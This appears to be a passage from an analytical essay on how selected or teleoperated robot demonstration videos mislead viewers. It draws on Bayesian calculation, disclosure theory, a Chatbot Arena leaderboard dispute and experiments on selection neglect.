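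Tesla responded within days with another film, less than 90 seconds long. Bloomberg's *Musk counters Tesla bot blowback with video asserting progress* (2024) describes it as showing Optimus walking around a factory, finding its charging dock and climbing stairs. According to the opening caption, the robot could now "explore unseen spaces autonomously". In the final scenes it hands out bottled water and popcorn to people who point at what they want, a task it had needed human help with at the party. That caption describes only the robot's navigation as autonomous. Tesla also promoted its use of AI to train the robot to interact with people, but a human operator can still control a robot trained with AI. Two years later, Understanding AI judged that the robots' hardware had been good enough for tending a bar but their software had not.

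In September 2026, the T800, a humanoid from the Chinese company EngineAI, threw punches and kicks in front of the public at IFA, the consumer electronics show in Berlin. The teaser for *À l’IFA 2026, les robots humanoïdes passent aux coups de poing* (Loupia, 2026) describes the humanoids as striking "sous contrôle" (under control) and sometimes without warning. "Under control" could mean that a person was steering them, or only that staff kept them in check. In *IFA 2026* (IFA Berlin, 2026), the organisers used the word "autonomous" for the machines that played football but not for the humanoids that danced and did backflips on the runway. People watching clips of the event online could not look around the hall for someone with a controller, as visitors could.

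### NEO, the home robot

The start-up 1X Technologies began taking pre-orders for NEO, a soft, fabric-covered humanoid robot for housework, on 28 October 2025. Customers could buy it for $20,000 or rent it for $499 a month, with deliveries due in 2026. The launch film lasted nearly ten minutes and soon had almost 30 million views on X, according to Gizmodo's *Neo Wants to Usher in the Era of ‘Robotics Slop’*.

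On the same day, *The Wall Street Journal* published a test of NEO that its columnist Joanna Stern had done at 1X's headquarters. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes Stern's findings that the robot nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt. Loading the dishwasher took five minutes, according to The Shortcut's *Neo 1X is a humanoid robot that’ll try to do the housework*. A person with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers was controlling the robot during all of these tasks. A voice in Stern's film explained, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Stern did not see NEO do anything by itself, although 1X supplied a video of it opening a door alone.

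However, 1X had marked the autonomous scenes in its launch film. Marques Brownlee, a YouTube technology reviewer, said the next day that the company had labelled two. Token Runner reports his examples as getting the door and putting away the dishes, while The Jerusalem Post describes the second as only taking away a plastic cup to clean it. Both may well describe the same scene, but a viewer who hears that a robot can put away the dishes will expect it to handle much more than one cup. A person partly or fully controlled the robot for the remaining chores.

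The label was text from the robot's AI planning software, laid over the picture. It expected too much of someone watching an advertisement, who had to know that the text meant the robot was acting alone and then infer that a person was steering in the scenes without it. The Jerusalem Post's article begins by describing a robot that "appears capable of folding clothes, cleaning, and washing dishes on its own", and only later explains that it needed help. A caption on the teleoperated scenes would have prevented the impression that the robot was working alone.

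Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, replied to Brownlee on X the same day. He wrote that every action the film presented as AI was "100% autonomous". He said 1X hoped that the robots it shipped in 2026 would do most things by themselves, but had deliberately promised only what NEO could already do. Nobody has disproved his claim about the film, but it does not answer Brownlee's main objection, that 1X was taking customers' money for abilities NEO did not yet have. The rest of the reply is hard to reconcile with 1X's website, which told customers that "NEO works autonomously by default" and that they could schedule a human expert for any chore it did not know. In November 2025, NeuroLogica Blog wrote that, according to early reports, NEO could do almost no domestic chores by itself.

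1X was clearer on its order page, *NEO*, which promises "basic autonomy" on arrival, gives answering the door as an example, and puts laundry under the scheduled expert service. Børnich was also frank with Stern, comparing the robot's clumsiness to the flawed images that AI programs produce and calling it "robotics slop" that customers would accept until it improved. The order page and the *Journal* together gave a fair idea of the product, which someone who had only seen the film probably would not have had.

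1X has since claimed much more. According to The Robot Report, the company says a newer AI model lets NEO iron a shirt, operate a toilet seat and brush a person's hair without any examples of those tasks in its training data. Dar Sleeper, a 1X vice-president, told the podcast Modern CTO about the fourth day of shooting a video about the model, but the length of the shoot isn't evidence of how many attempts each scene took, since the crew may have had many scenes to film. In late summer 2026, 1X was still aiming to put robots in homes by the end of the year, and it had told *The Wall Street Journal* that families with young children could not take part in its testing programme.

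### Why a humanlike body and a single clip mislead

Hurst, the Agility Robotics cofounder who warned that dancing humanoids invite misleading assumptions, also told Ars Technica that many start-ups "do kind of prey on that" to raise money. Even Karol Hausman, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, admits to being bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. Robots can do acrobatics that are very difficult for people, but picking up a can of Coke is very hard for them.

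Dancing is easier than it looks because, as the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." Handling objects is harder because a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when a robot picks them up. In February 2026, Unitree's humanoids performed spins and backflips alongside human martial artists at a televised gala in Beijing. Nobody was steering them, and the routine was a big improvement on the previous year's stiff walk with handkerchiefs. Labelling the film as autonomous would have been accurate, but viewers would still have learned little about whether the robots could pack a box.

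Sergey Levine, another cofounder of Physical Intelligence and a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that no single demonstration can capture how well a robot generalises. A robot may pour a glass of wine on film, but "can it pour it out of any bottle and into any glass"? Each new bottle, glass or room is a separate test, and one clip covers one combination. Just ten kinds of bottle, ten kinds of glass and ten places to stand them would make 1,000 combinations, too many to film, so Levine recommends large-scale tests in real settings that produce numbers. A montage of 20 different kitchens would be better evidence than a clip of one, but the company would still have chosen the kitchens.

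Levine's company sells robot software and benefits if people value generality over acrobatics, but its results support the argument. Holson thought it "wild" that Physical Intelligence had done most of the challenge tasks so quickly, but the robot failed nearly half the time, even after training specifically for them. The field is also moving fast. In August 2026, Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after a single human demonstration.

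### The case for filming teleoperated robots

Teleoperation is a normal part of building a robot. Many robots now learn by imitation, so someone has to steer them through a task many times to produce the examples. Physical Intelligence trained its sock-turning robot this way, and 1X wants operators in customers' homes for the same reason. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," Børnich told *The Wall Street Journal*. The chief executive of another robot maker, Zeroth, has argued that remote operation in the home will be necessary for safety.

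Remote control could even be the product. Crowe, an editor at the trade publication The Robot Report, urged 1X to market NEO as a way for cleaners and carers to work from miles away. The company could sell this service long before its robots became autonomous, and customers would get what they were promised. Crowe added that 1X would need to be upfront about when a person was in control. Daring Fireball, however, called the plan to train NEO on footage from its operators "nothing but a scam". That seems too harsh for a company that labelled its autonomous scenes and let a reporter meet the operator, though customers were paying in advance for abilities that might be delayed.

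A video of a teleoperated robot can be fair evidence of what its hardware can do. If a person can steer a robot through clearing a table, its hands are strong and precise enough for the job, which an engineer or investor may want to know. Failures under teleoperation also help locate a problem. When NEO nearly fell over in front of Stern, a person was choosing its movements, so the lack of a good AI model was probably not the main problem. The body, the balance software or the controls may have been at fault, and better AI would not necessarily fix them.

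## How much does one successful clip prove?

The hypothetical table-clearing robot succeeds in only 1 attempt in 20, but its maker chose a clip with no visible faults from 50 takes. How much a buyer should learn from that clip depends mostly on the 49 unseen takes.

### The chance of at least one good take

Let *p* be the chance that a single take succeeds, and *n* the number of takes. Each take fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the takes are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

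1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the table robot, *p* is 0.05 and *n* is 50. The probability that all 50 takes fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the company has a 92% chance of getting at least one success to publish. On average it will have two or three to choose from. Fourteen takes are enough for a better than even chance of at least one success. A company that keeps filming until a take works avoids the 8% risk of ending up with nothing.

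Real takes are rarely quite independent. If the crew learns from the failures and moves the plates closer together, later takes succeed more often, but the conditions are no longer ordinary. If the failures share a cause, extra takes help less. For example, a robot might always work in 5% of kitchens and never in the others. Fifty takes in one randomly chosen kitchen would then give the company only a 5% chance of a success, while one take in each of 50 kitchens would bring that chance back to 92%.

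### From the clip to the robot

The buyer wants to reason in the other direction, from the clip to the robot's success rate. Using Bayes' rule, the buyer starts with the odds between two possibilities and multiplies them by how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose the robot succeeds either 5% or 90% of the time, and the buyer considers these equally likely.

If the company announces a single take beforehand and promises to publish it whatever happens, the probability of a successful clip is 0.90 for the reliable robot and 0.05 for the poor one. A success multiplies the odds in favour of the reliable robot by 0.90/0.05, or 18. A buyer who started at even odds should then favour it by 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

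If the company publishes the best of 50 takes, the reliable robot is practically certain to produce a success and the poor one has a 92% chance, and their clips could look identical. The reliable robot is therefore only about 1.08 times (1/0.92) as likely to produce a successful clip. A buyer who thought the robot had a 50% chance of being reliable should now put it at 52%.

| Takes filmed | Chance that the poor robot yields a clip | Multiplier in favour of the reliable robot | Buyer's probability that the robot is reliable |
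|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.08 | 52% |

The buyer's starting estimate also matters. A buyer who thinks that only one home robot in ten is reliable should put the chance that the robot in the clip is reliable at 67% after seeing a take announced in advance, but at only 11% after seeing a clip chosen as the best of 50 takes.

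Telling the buyer that the clip was the best of 50 takes would therefore help only a little, by preventing overconfidence. Adding that only one take succeeded would all but rule out a 90% success rate, because a robot that reliable would essentially never fail 49 times out of 50. The number of successes matters as much as the number of attempts, unless the company stopped at its first success, in which case every earlier take must have failed.

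### When nobody knows the number of takes

Most companies publish neither figure, so the viewer has to average over the possibilities. Suppose the viewer thinks the company is equally likely to have filmed one take or 50. The poor robot then produces a successful clip about 49% of the time (halfway between 5% and 92%), and the reliable robot about 95% of the time. The multiplier is just under 2, so a viewer who began 50% confident that the robot is reliable should end about 66% confident.

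That is lower than 73%, the midpoint of the two answers in the table. A poor robot seldom succeeds on a single take, so clips of poor robots come mostly from companies that filmed many. A clip is therefore evidence of a long shoot, and in this example seeing it should raise the probability that the company filmed 50 takes from 50% to 67%.

Selection can also happen when no company chooses among its takes. If 20 companies each film one take of a robot that succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a success. If only one does, people share its clip and the other 19 companies post nothing. The successful company can truthfully say it got the shot on the first take, but viewers who saw the clip because it was impressive should still discount it.

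### What a run of announced trials adds

Repeated trials give much better evidence if the company commits to the number of trials beforehand and publishes every result, but they still leave more doubt than people might expect. Suppose a robot succeeds 20 times in 20 tries. A robot with a true failure rate of 14% would do this about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, or about one failure a week for a robot that clears the table once a day.

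A robot that succeeds in ten out of ten tries, the highest possible score on one task in the RoboDojo benchmark, could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successes in a row, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. Few marketing departments would film that many, but an engineering team that tests its product properly may already have the results.

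A long uncut film is an easier improvement. The poor robot clears three tables in a row only once in 8,000 attempts, so its maker is unlikely to get such a film just by trying repeatedly. A robot that works half the time does it once in eight attempts, so its maker could get the film in an afternoon. An unbroken run therefore rules out the worst robots but not the mediocre ones.

### What a "success" can hide

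So far each take has counted as either a success or a failure, but a robot can finish a task after several tries or cause harm along the way. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,301 recordings of real robots handling objects and labelled each one for task completion, retries, and harm such as collisions and spills. An AI model first labelled the recordings, and people reviewed about half of the results.

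The robots finished the task in 58% of the recordings. In 38.9% of those successes, the robot did some harm, had to retry a step, or both. In one pair of recordings, both robots install a cylinder, but one drops it and has to try again. A simple success rate would count the two runs as equal, but on the 0-to-5 quality scale that Navasardyan and colleagues devised, the clean run scores 5.0 and the other 4.0.

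These percentages do not describe robots in general, because the recordings come from 23 sources, some of which exist specifically to study failures. The sources also defined success differently. In some, the robot had to reach the goal, while in others a run counted if it had no recorded anomaly or scored above a threshold. In one set of human comparisons, an evaluator could credit a robot for lifting an object that it then dropped. A company that announces a success rate can also choose its own definition of success.

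Viewers may miss flaws that appear on screen. Two people who compared 200 pairs of recordings for the study sometimes overlooked brief retries or harmful events, even though they were looking for differences in quality. Most people watching an advertisement are not looking for such differences.

A flawless take doesn't prove much either. If the same share of the table robot's successes were clean, about 3% of its attempts would be clean successes. With 50 takes, the company would have a 79% chance of getting at least one.

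### Should buyers treat silence as bad news?

A buyer might also learn something when a company doesn't publish its product's success rate. A company whose robot works 19 times out of 20 has good reason to publish that figure, so a company that publishes nothing may have a bad one. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out this idea in 1981.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "There are at least three apples in the box." By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Buyers will pay only for the worst quality consistent with the seller's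 statement, so the seller does best by stating the exact number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never buy again, the kind of seller with the most to gain from misleading them.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. The salesman can always show everything, so he will never choose a report that earns him less than full disclosure would. Buyers who understand his strategy judge quality correctly on average, so the gains from concealment must average zero across all possible products. Since none of these gains is negative, all of them must be zero, and buyers assume that anything withheld is unfavourable.

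If this theory applied to demonstration videos, viewers would assume the worst when a company didn't say how many takes it needed, and every company with a decent robot would publish its success rate. Most don't, and economists have noticed similar nondisclosure in other markets. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the field and lists the question of why sellers do not disclose everything as the first of three theoretical issues.

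Part of the answer is that the theory assumes buyers can easily check a seller's statements after the sale, as in Grossman's example of the number of apples in a box. To check that a robot succeeds 95% of the time, a buyer would have to run dozens of trials and then argue with the company about whether the kitchen was ordinary and whether a dropped fork counted as a failure. The theory also assumes that the seller knows the product's quality, but a start-up with a prototype may never have measured how often it works in ordinary homes. If some companies are silent because they don't know, silence no longer proves that a product is bad, and companies with bad products can stay silent without giving themselves away.

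Most importantly for video, Milgrom's buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," whereas viewers of a clip cannot. Milgrom recognised that this was an extreme assumption and suggested studying a salesman whose number of data points is random and impossible to check, but did not pursue the idea. More recent models study this kind of case. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), chance determines how many experiments the persuader can run, only the persuader knows the number, and the other side sees only the results the persuader chooses to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) has a similar set-up and defines a "naive belief" as one based on the disclosed results alone, ignoring the persuader's strategy. Someone with a naive belief would treat the best-of-50 clip as an announced take and be 95% sure of the robot when 52% was justified.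 Whether real viewers are this naive is a matter for experiments.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. A one-minute film is a similar case. The assumption is useful when the evidence is graded. If a salesman shows three test scores and the lowest is 70, the others are 70 or less. But if the only piece of data is a success, the buyer learns only that the unseen takes were no better than a success, which would be true however many of them failed.

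### When the best take is better evidence than a random one

Selected evidence is not always worse than a random sample. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares someone who sees one random result with someone who sees the highest of *k* results and knows it. Which of them makes better decisions depends on how the results vary.

Suppose judges score each take out of 100, and a robot's scores follow a bell curve around its typical level with a standard deviation of 10 points. One random take will typically be off by about 10 points. The best of ten takes will be about 15 points above the typical level on average, but it will vary by only about 6 points around that average. A viewer who knows the clip is the best of ten can subtract 15 and get a closer estimate than a random take would give, but one who assumes it is typical will overrate the robot by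 about 15 points on average.

The best takes vary less than single takes because a bell curve thins out quickly at the top, so the highest scores bunch together. Other distributions have a thicker upper tail and produce occasional flukes far above the rest. If the scores followed an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten would have a standard deviation of about 12, and a selected clip would be weaker evidence than an unselected one.

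Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition under which more selection helps or harms a viewer who sees a single reported result. It depends on *F*, the cumulative distribution of the random part of the score, which gives the probability that this part falls below any given value. More selection always helps if −log *F* is log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards), as it is for the bell curve, and always harms if −log *F* is log-convex, as it is for the exponential distribution. The Gumbel distribution is the dividing line, where taking the best of *k* raises every score by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. With a bell curve, a viewer who knew *k* would come ever closer to learning the robot's true level as *k* grew.

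The usual demonstration video doesn't meet these conditions. The company hasn't said how many takes it filmed, and the clip shows that the robot cleared the table but gives no graded score. When each take can only succeed or fail, the best of 50 is nearly always a success, so it hardly varies. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) modeled yes-or-no outcomes in *Persuasion Bias in Science* and found that selective reporting harms the person deciding whether to accept a treatment when accepting it is costly enough.

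An earlier version of the 2021 paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018), considers people who don't know how much selection took place. Uncertainty about *k* tends to make their decisions worse, but with bell-curve scores and an even chance that *k* is one or two, they often still do better than with a random result. People who expect no selection accept too often. If they begin undecided and the scores are symmetric, moving from one draw to the best of two leaves them no worse off, because the extra mistaken acceptances exactly match the mistaken rejections they avoid. Sceptical buyers, who begin strongly inclined to refuse, can even gain. These results concern graded scores, and it would be rash to extend them to a pass-or-fail clip chosen from 50.

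Selecting from many takes does help show whether a robot can do a task at all. The table robot would fail a single announced take 95% of the time, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that it can't clear a table. In fifty takes, it would succeed at least once 92% of the time. Publishing one success in 50 is therefore a sensible way for a research group to prove that something is possible, as long as nobody treats the film as a measure of reliability.

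### Best-of-n on an AI leaderboard

Outsiders can rarely measure how much selection inflates the performance shown in a company's videos, because they never see the discarded takes. Researchers have measured something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

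Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site under aliases and published the score of only the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta on the main leaderboard, shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic labs. The AI blogger Simon Willison said the practice felt like a classic example of gaming a leaderboard.

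Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck. The highest of several scores is on average higher than a single score, just as the best of ten takes was about 15 points above the robot's typical level. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In their simulations, a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one if only the weaker family had several private entries. Their estimates of the size of the effect are inconsistent. The main text gives about 50 points for testing 20 versions, while a summary in the same section gives about 100 for testing ten.

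LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation unrelated to the real site. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It said any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. It also pointed out that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and employs many of the paper's authors. Singh and colleagues had disclosed that Cohere took part.

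LMArena was right that the difference between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, since their margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. But a company that picks the higher of two scores benefits from that noise, so this does not answer the complaint. An advantage of 11 points is modest, but it could still move a model past a few rivals when four of them are within 17 points of one another. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark its score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release.

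Even without private testing, the top place on a leaderboard is partly luck. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 paper, simulated drawing a new set of test questions, using data modelled on a different leaderboard. The reported winner was the best model only 0–58% of the time, depending on the task. A method that accounted for this luck produced lists of 8 to 35 models, any of which might have been the best.

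The operators make their most useful argument in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that separates luck from real differences between versions. If a company tests 20 versions and releases the one that is truly best, its customers get a better model, and helping companies find that model is part of a benchmark's job. This defence is fair if the company releases the version it tested, though Singh and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees this. It does not apply to the table robot, because all 50 takes came from the same machine, so picking the best one did not give the company a better robot to sell. New votes also gradually correct a lucky score on the leaderboard, but the published clip stays the same however often the robot fails in customers' homes.

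## Do viewers allow for the footage that was left out?

Experiments on other kinds of selected evidence suggest that many viewers would treat the table robot's best take as typical, but that a good number would not.

### Advertised funds

One company often runs many mutual funds, which pool investors' money. Some will do well by luck, so a fund's good record means less if the company picked it from many. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, first checked which funds companies advertise. Funds picked at random would have a median performance rank near the 50th percentile, but the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and the 100th.

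Koehler and Mercer then ran two controlled experiments. In the first, novice investors and financial professionals responded to fund advertisements that showed past performance. Both groups treated the results as typical unless the advertisement made clear that the company had selected them. The professionals' mistake is more surprising, because they should know that companies advertise their best-performing funds. The second experiment involved a large, well-known company. A simple cue about the "sample space", the full set of results the advertised ones came from, was enough to correct the mistake, although people's skill in statistical reasoning also mattered.

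Koehler and Mercer concluded that people generally understand selection and know that selected data are worth less, but don't think about the results they can't see. A standard warning doesn't necessarily make them think about those results. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) found in seven experiments that the disclosure the SEC requires in fund advertisements does not work.

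### Numbers kept off the screen

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this explanation more directly in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer they came to the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed some of the other five. Participants who had guessed "above" saw every remaining number over 100, and saw lower ones only if there were fewer than three high ones. Participants were told the rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin.

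In one task, participants estimated the average of six numbers but saw only four, 150 first and then 110, 150 and 110. The computer showed all the high numbers, so the two missing ones had to be low, and low numbers averaged 70. The best estimate was therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110, while the average of the visible numbers was 130. The 74 participants who faced this selection answered 119 on average. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and answered 110.

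Most participants made either the full correction or none, so the average of 119 does not mean that everyone made half of it. Enke scored each answer on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Across the main experiment and two variations, about 60% of the 224 participants were best described by exactly 0 or exactly 1, and 51 people simply averaged what they saw. Only about half of the participants answered consistently enough to reveal a stable method, and 87% of those either corrected fully or did not correct at all. If film audiences behave the same way, a clip will mislead some viewers a great deal and others hardly at all.

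The mistake lowered participants' expected earnings from the estimates to €6.33, against €10.32 in the control group. Most could do the reasoning when asked. Almost 80% gave the right answer when Enke asked for the likely average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it. Another 75 people neglected the missing numbers just as much after doing six extra tasks and learning the true answer each time.

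Perhaps participants never thought of the missing numbers. To check this, Enke had the computer choose at random which numbers to show, so that there was no bias to correct. Participants saw four of eight numbers and should have counted each missing one as 100, the average of all the possible values. Many again averaged only the numbers they saw. In a further version, a sentence in the instructions and on the screen told 72 participants to pay attention also to the numbers they were not shown. Average neglect was 0.30 in this group and 0.50 in a comparison group without the hint. The hint removed a large part of the error, though it gave participants no new information. The remaining error suggests that some people thought of the missing numbers but did not know what to do about them.

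Harder arithmetic also made people more likely to forget the missing numbers. In two versions, every low number was a 70, so participants who had guessed "above" only had to remember that anything missing was a 70. The high numbers were all 130 in one version and a mixture such as 104, 114 and 148 in the other. People neglected the missing numbers much more with the mixture, although correcting for them was just as easy. Enke's explanation is that people who are busy working with what they can see have less attention left for what they can't. A fast film with music and a voice-over would presumably also take up viewers' attention.

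### When the sender wants to impress

Unlike the computer in Enke's experiment, a company stands to gain from what it selects, and people may be more careful with someone who wants to impress them. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game in which a "sender" holds private information and can choose to reveal it to a "receiver", who then has to act. If Grossman's reasoning about the boxes of apples held here, receivers would assume the worst when a sender stayed silent.

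Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, at least without repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. A company that does not publish its number of attempts may likewise expect viewers not to be sceptical enough about the omission.

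The result about feedback seems to conflict with Enke's, where practice with feedback did not reduce neglect. The tasks were different, and a receiver who repeatedly learns that silence hid bad news may adopt a simple rule ("silence is bad") that Enke's participants could not use. Either way, most households will buy at most one home robot and will get feedback only after paying for it.

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection*, more closely reproduced the situation of a company choosing between takes. They had people play out a model by Di Tillio and colleagues, whose work on the best of several results appeared earlier. In an early version of the experiment, described in Christopher Cotton's 2017 slides, a "researcher" draws one piece of evidence and either reports it or draws a second piece to report. An "evaluator" sees only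 the report and decides whether to approve the project. The researcher should report a good first result and try again after a bad one, and the evaluator should allow for this.

Players in the researcher's role behaved as the theory predicts, but evaluators departed from it significantly. In theory, being able to choose sometimes hurts the researcher, because evaluators who know that bad results get a second chance find a good report less convincing and may refuse projects they would otherwise have approved. In the experiment, researchers always gained from this ability. This suggests that evaluators did not discount good reports enough, although Degan and colleagues found that evaluators' behaviour mostly moved in the predicted direction when conditions changed.

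Evaluators who were inclined to approve, or roughly neutral, did better when the researcher could choose which result to report, and those inclined to refuse did worse, as the theory predicts. If a researcher tries again after every bad result, a bad report means two bad draws. That is a strong reason to refuse, which helps someone who would otherwise have approved. A sceptic needs a convincing reason to approve, and the second chance makes a good report less convincing. Most people considering a $20,000 home robot are in the sceptic's position, because they will not buy one unless something persuades them.

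### Expectations raised by the word "AI"

The evidence discussed so far does not concern AI. Two recent experiments do concern AI products, but they tested claims and labels, not selected evidence.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary office mouse and had them click back and forth between targets of different sizes and distances. Each student did this three times. Once, they used the mouse with no claims attached. Another time, they were told that machine learning was correcting their movements, and on the remaining occasion that an AI system was adjusting the mouse to their pulse and perspiration, supposedly measured by a sensor under the other hand. Both systems were fake. The experimenters even staged a small connection error to make the set-up more believable.

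| What the students were told | Expected performance (1 = worse, 7 = better) | Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | Wrong clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mouse | 3.61 | 5.54 | 9.0% |
| Mouse with predictive AI | 5.57 | 5.57 | 8.2% |
| Mouse with AI and a biosensor | 5.64 | 5.60 | 9.0% |

The students expected to do much better with AI but did not. The small differences in their performance were well within chance. Their ratings of workload and ease of use after each round did not differ reliably either. In interviews, though, many said that the mouse with predictive AI had felt "smoother" or "faster", and none suspected a trick even when asked about deception directly. Trying a product therefore does not always correct an inflated expectation.

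This is a small study of students, nearly all from technical subjects. The question about expected performance also asked them to compare the mice, which can lead people to expect a difference. Earlier studies of fake AI support have had mixed results, and in some, people still rated their performance higher after using the system. The effect on expectations is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from a technical description by an experimenter in a laboratory, and people have more reason to believe an experimenter than an advertisement.

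The other study seems to suggest the opposite. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 people in the United States to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. On the next screen, participants read that they had fallen ill and received less cover than they had hoped for, and learned whether the company had really used AI to calculate it. They then rated the company on scales from 1 to 7.

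Companies that had falsely claimed to use AI got an average rating of 2.44, almost the same as the 2.49 for companies that had truthfully claimed it, and participants felt about equally betrayed by both. But companies that falsely denied using AI scored much lower than those that truthfully said they did not use it, 2.12 against 3.39. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that people have seen so many inflated AI claims that they now expect companies to overstate. If so, viewers might already be discounting what they see in demonstration videos.

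This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiment did not measure what participants expected companies to do. Every participant also received disappointing cover, and all the ratings were low, so a lie had less room to lower them further. With about 100 people in each group, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

The choice of product is an even bigger problem. People rated an honest company that used AI nearly a full point lower than an honest company that did not, so AI was unwelcome for this product. Learning that a person had calculated their cover after all may have come as a relief, which would offset any annoyance at the lie. By contrast, someone who buys a robot that cannot clear the table has lost something they wanted. Forgiving an exaggeration after finding out about it also does not protect a buyer the way seeing through it beforehand does.

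### Do these results carry over to films?

None of these experiments used demonstration videos, so applying their results to one takes some judgement. In some ways, a video makes the problem harder. Enke's participants knew how many numbers there were and exactly how the computer chose which to hide. Someone watching a robot video usually knows neither the number of takes nor how the company chose among them, so they couldn't work out the right correction even if they thought of the missing footage. Enke deliberately made the problem simple and expected people to find real cases much harder.

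A film may also persuade people in ways that a table of returns does not. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) argues that home robot companies use expressive faces, soft surfaces and curated demonstration videos to build trust before anyone has observed what the robots can do. This position paper by robotics researchers does not test the effect of the videos, but it cites research in which exposure to fictional robots raised people's expectations of real ones, and in which cuteness made a robot's face seem more trustworthy.

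There are also reasons to expect less neglect. One of Enke's versions used only two numbers, so participants who did not see the second had just one to work with, like a viewer with one clip. Their average neglect was only 0.22, and at least half made essentially no error on a typical task. Fewer numbers meant less to calculate, and perhaps more chance of noticing that one was missing. Viewers of a short, plain clip of one robot doing one chore might likewise wonder about the other takes. But these participants knew for certain that there was a second number.

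The best argument that viewers discount technology films is that people know what advertisements are for. Some viewers surely do discount them, such as Steve Newman and the early critics of the Gemini film. But knowing about advertising did not protect the investors in Koehler and Mercer's study, including professionals who were about as well placed as anyone to be suspicious. Fund advertisements at least include a number that investors can compare with other funds, while viewers have little to compare a robot video with except other robot videos, which companies have also selected.

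Viewers who lower their trust in every successful clip by the same amount, because they don't know how many takes were filmed, will still trust the best of 50 takes too much and a take announced in advance far too little. Pagliarani and colleagues call the ability to tell such cases apart "resolution". People with poor resolution trust a robot equally whether it succeeds at grasping 60% or 90% of the time. General cynicism lowers trust without improving resolution, and it gives an honest company no reward for publishing all its takes.

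It seems most likely that a sizeable minority of viewers take a selected clip more or less at face value, another group allows for selection if they have enough information, and the rest fall in between or are inconsistent. The evidence does not support a percentage for demonstration videos. Enke's 51 out of 224 comes from students and others who signed up for a laboratory in Bonn and worked on an arithmetic problem.

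### An experiment with real clips

Researchers could test this cheaply with existing recordings. The RoboDojo benchmark publishes videos of all its official trials along with the scores, so an experimenter could take one successful clip from a control program that succeeded in two of ten trials and another from a program that succeeded in nine. Each participant would watch one clip and estimate how many of the ten trials had succeeded, with a bonus for accuracy.

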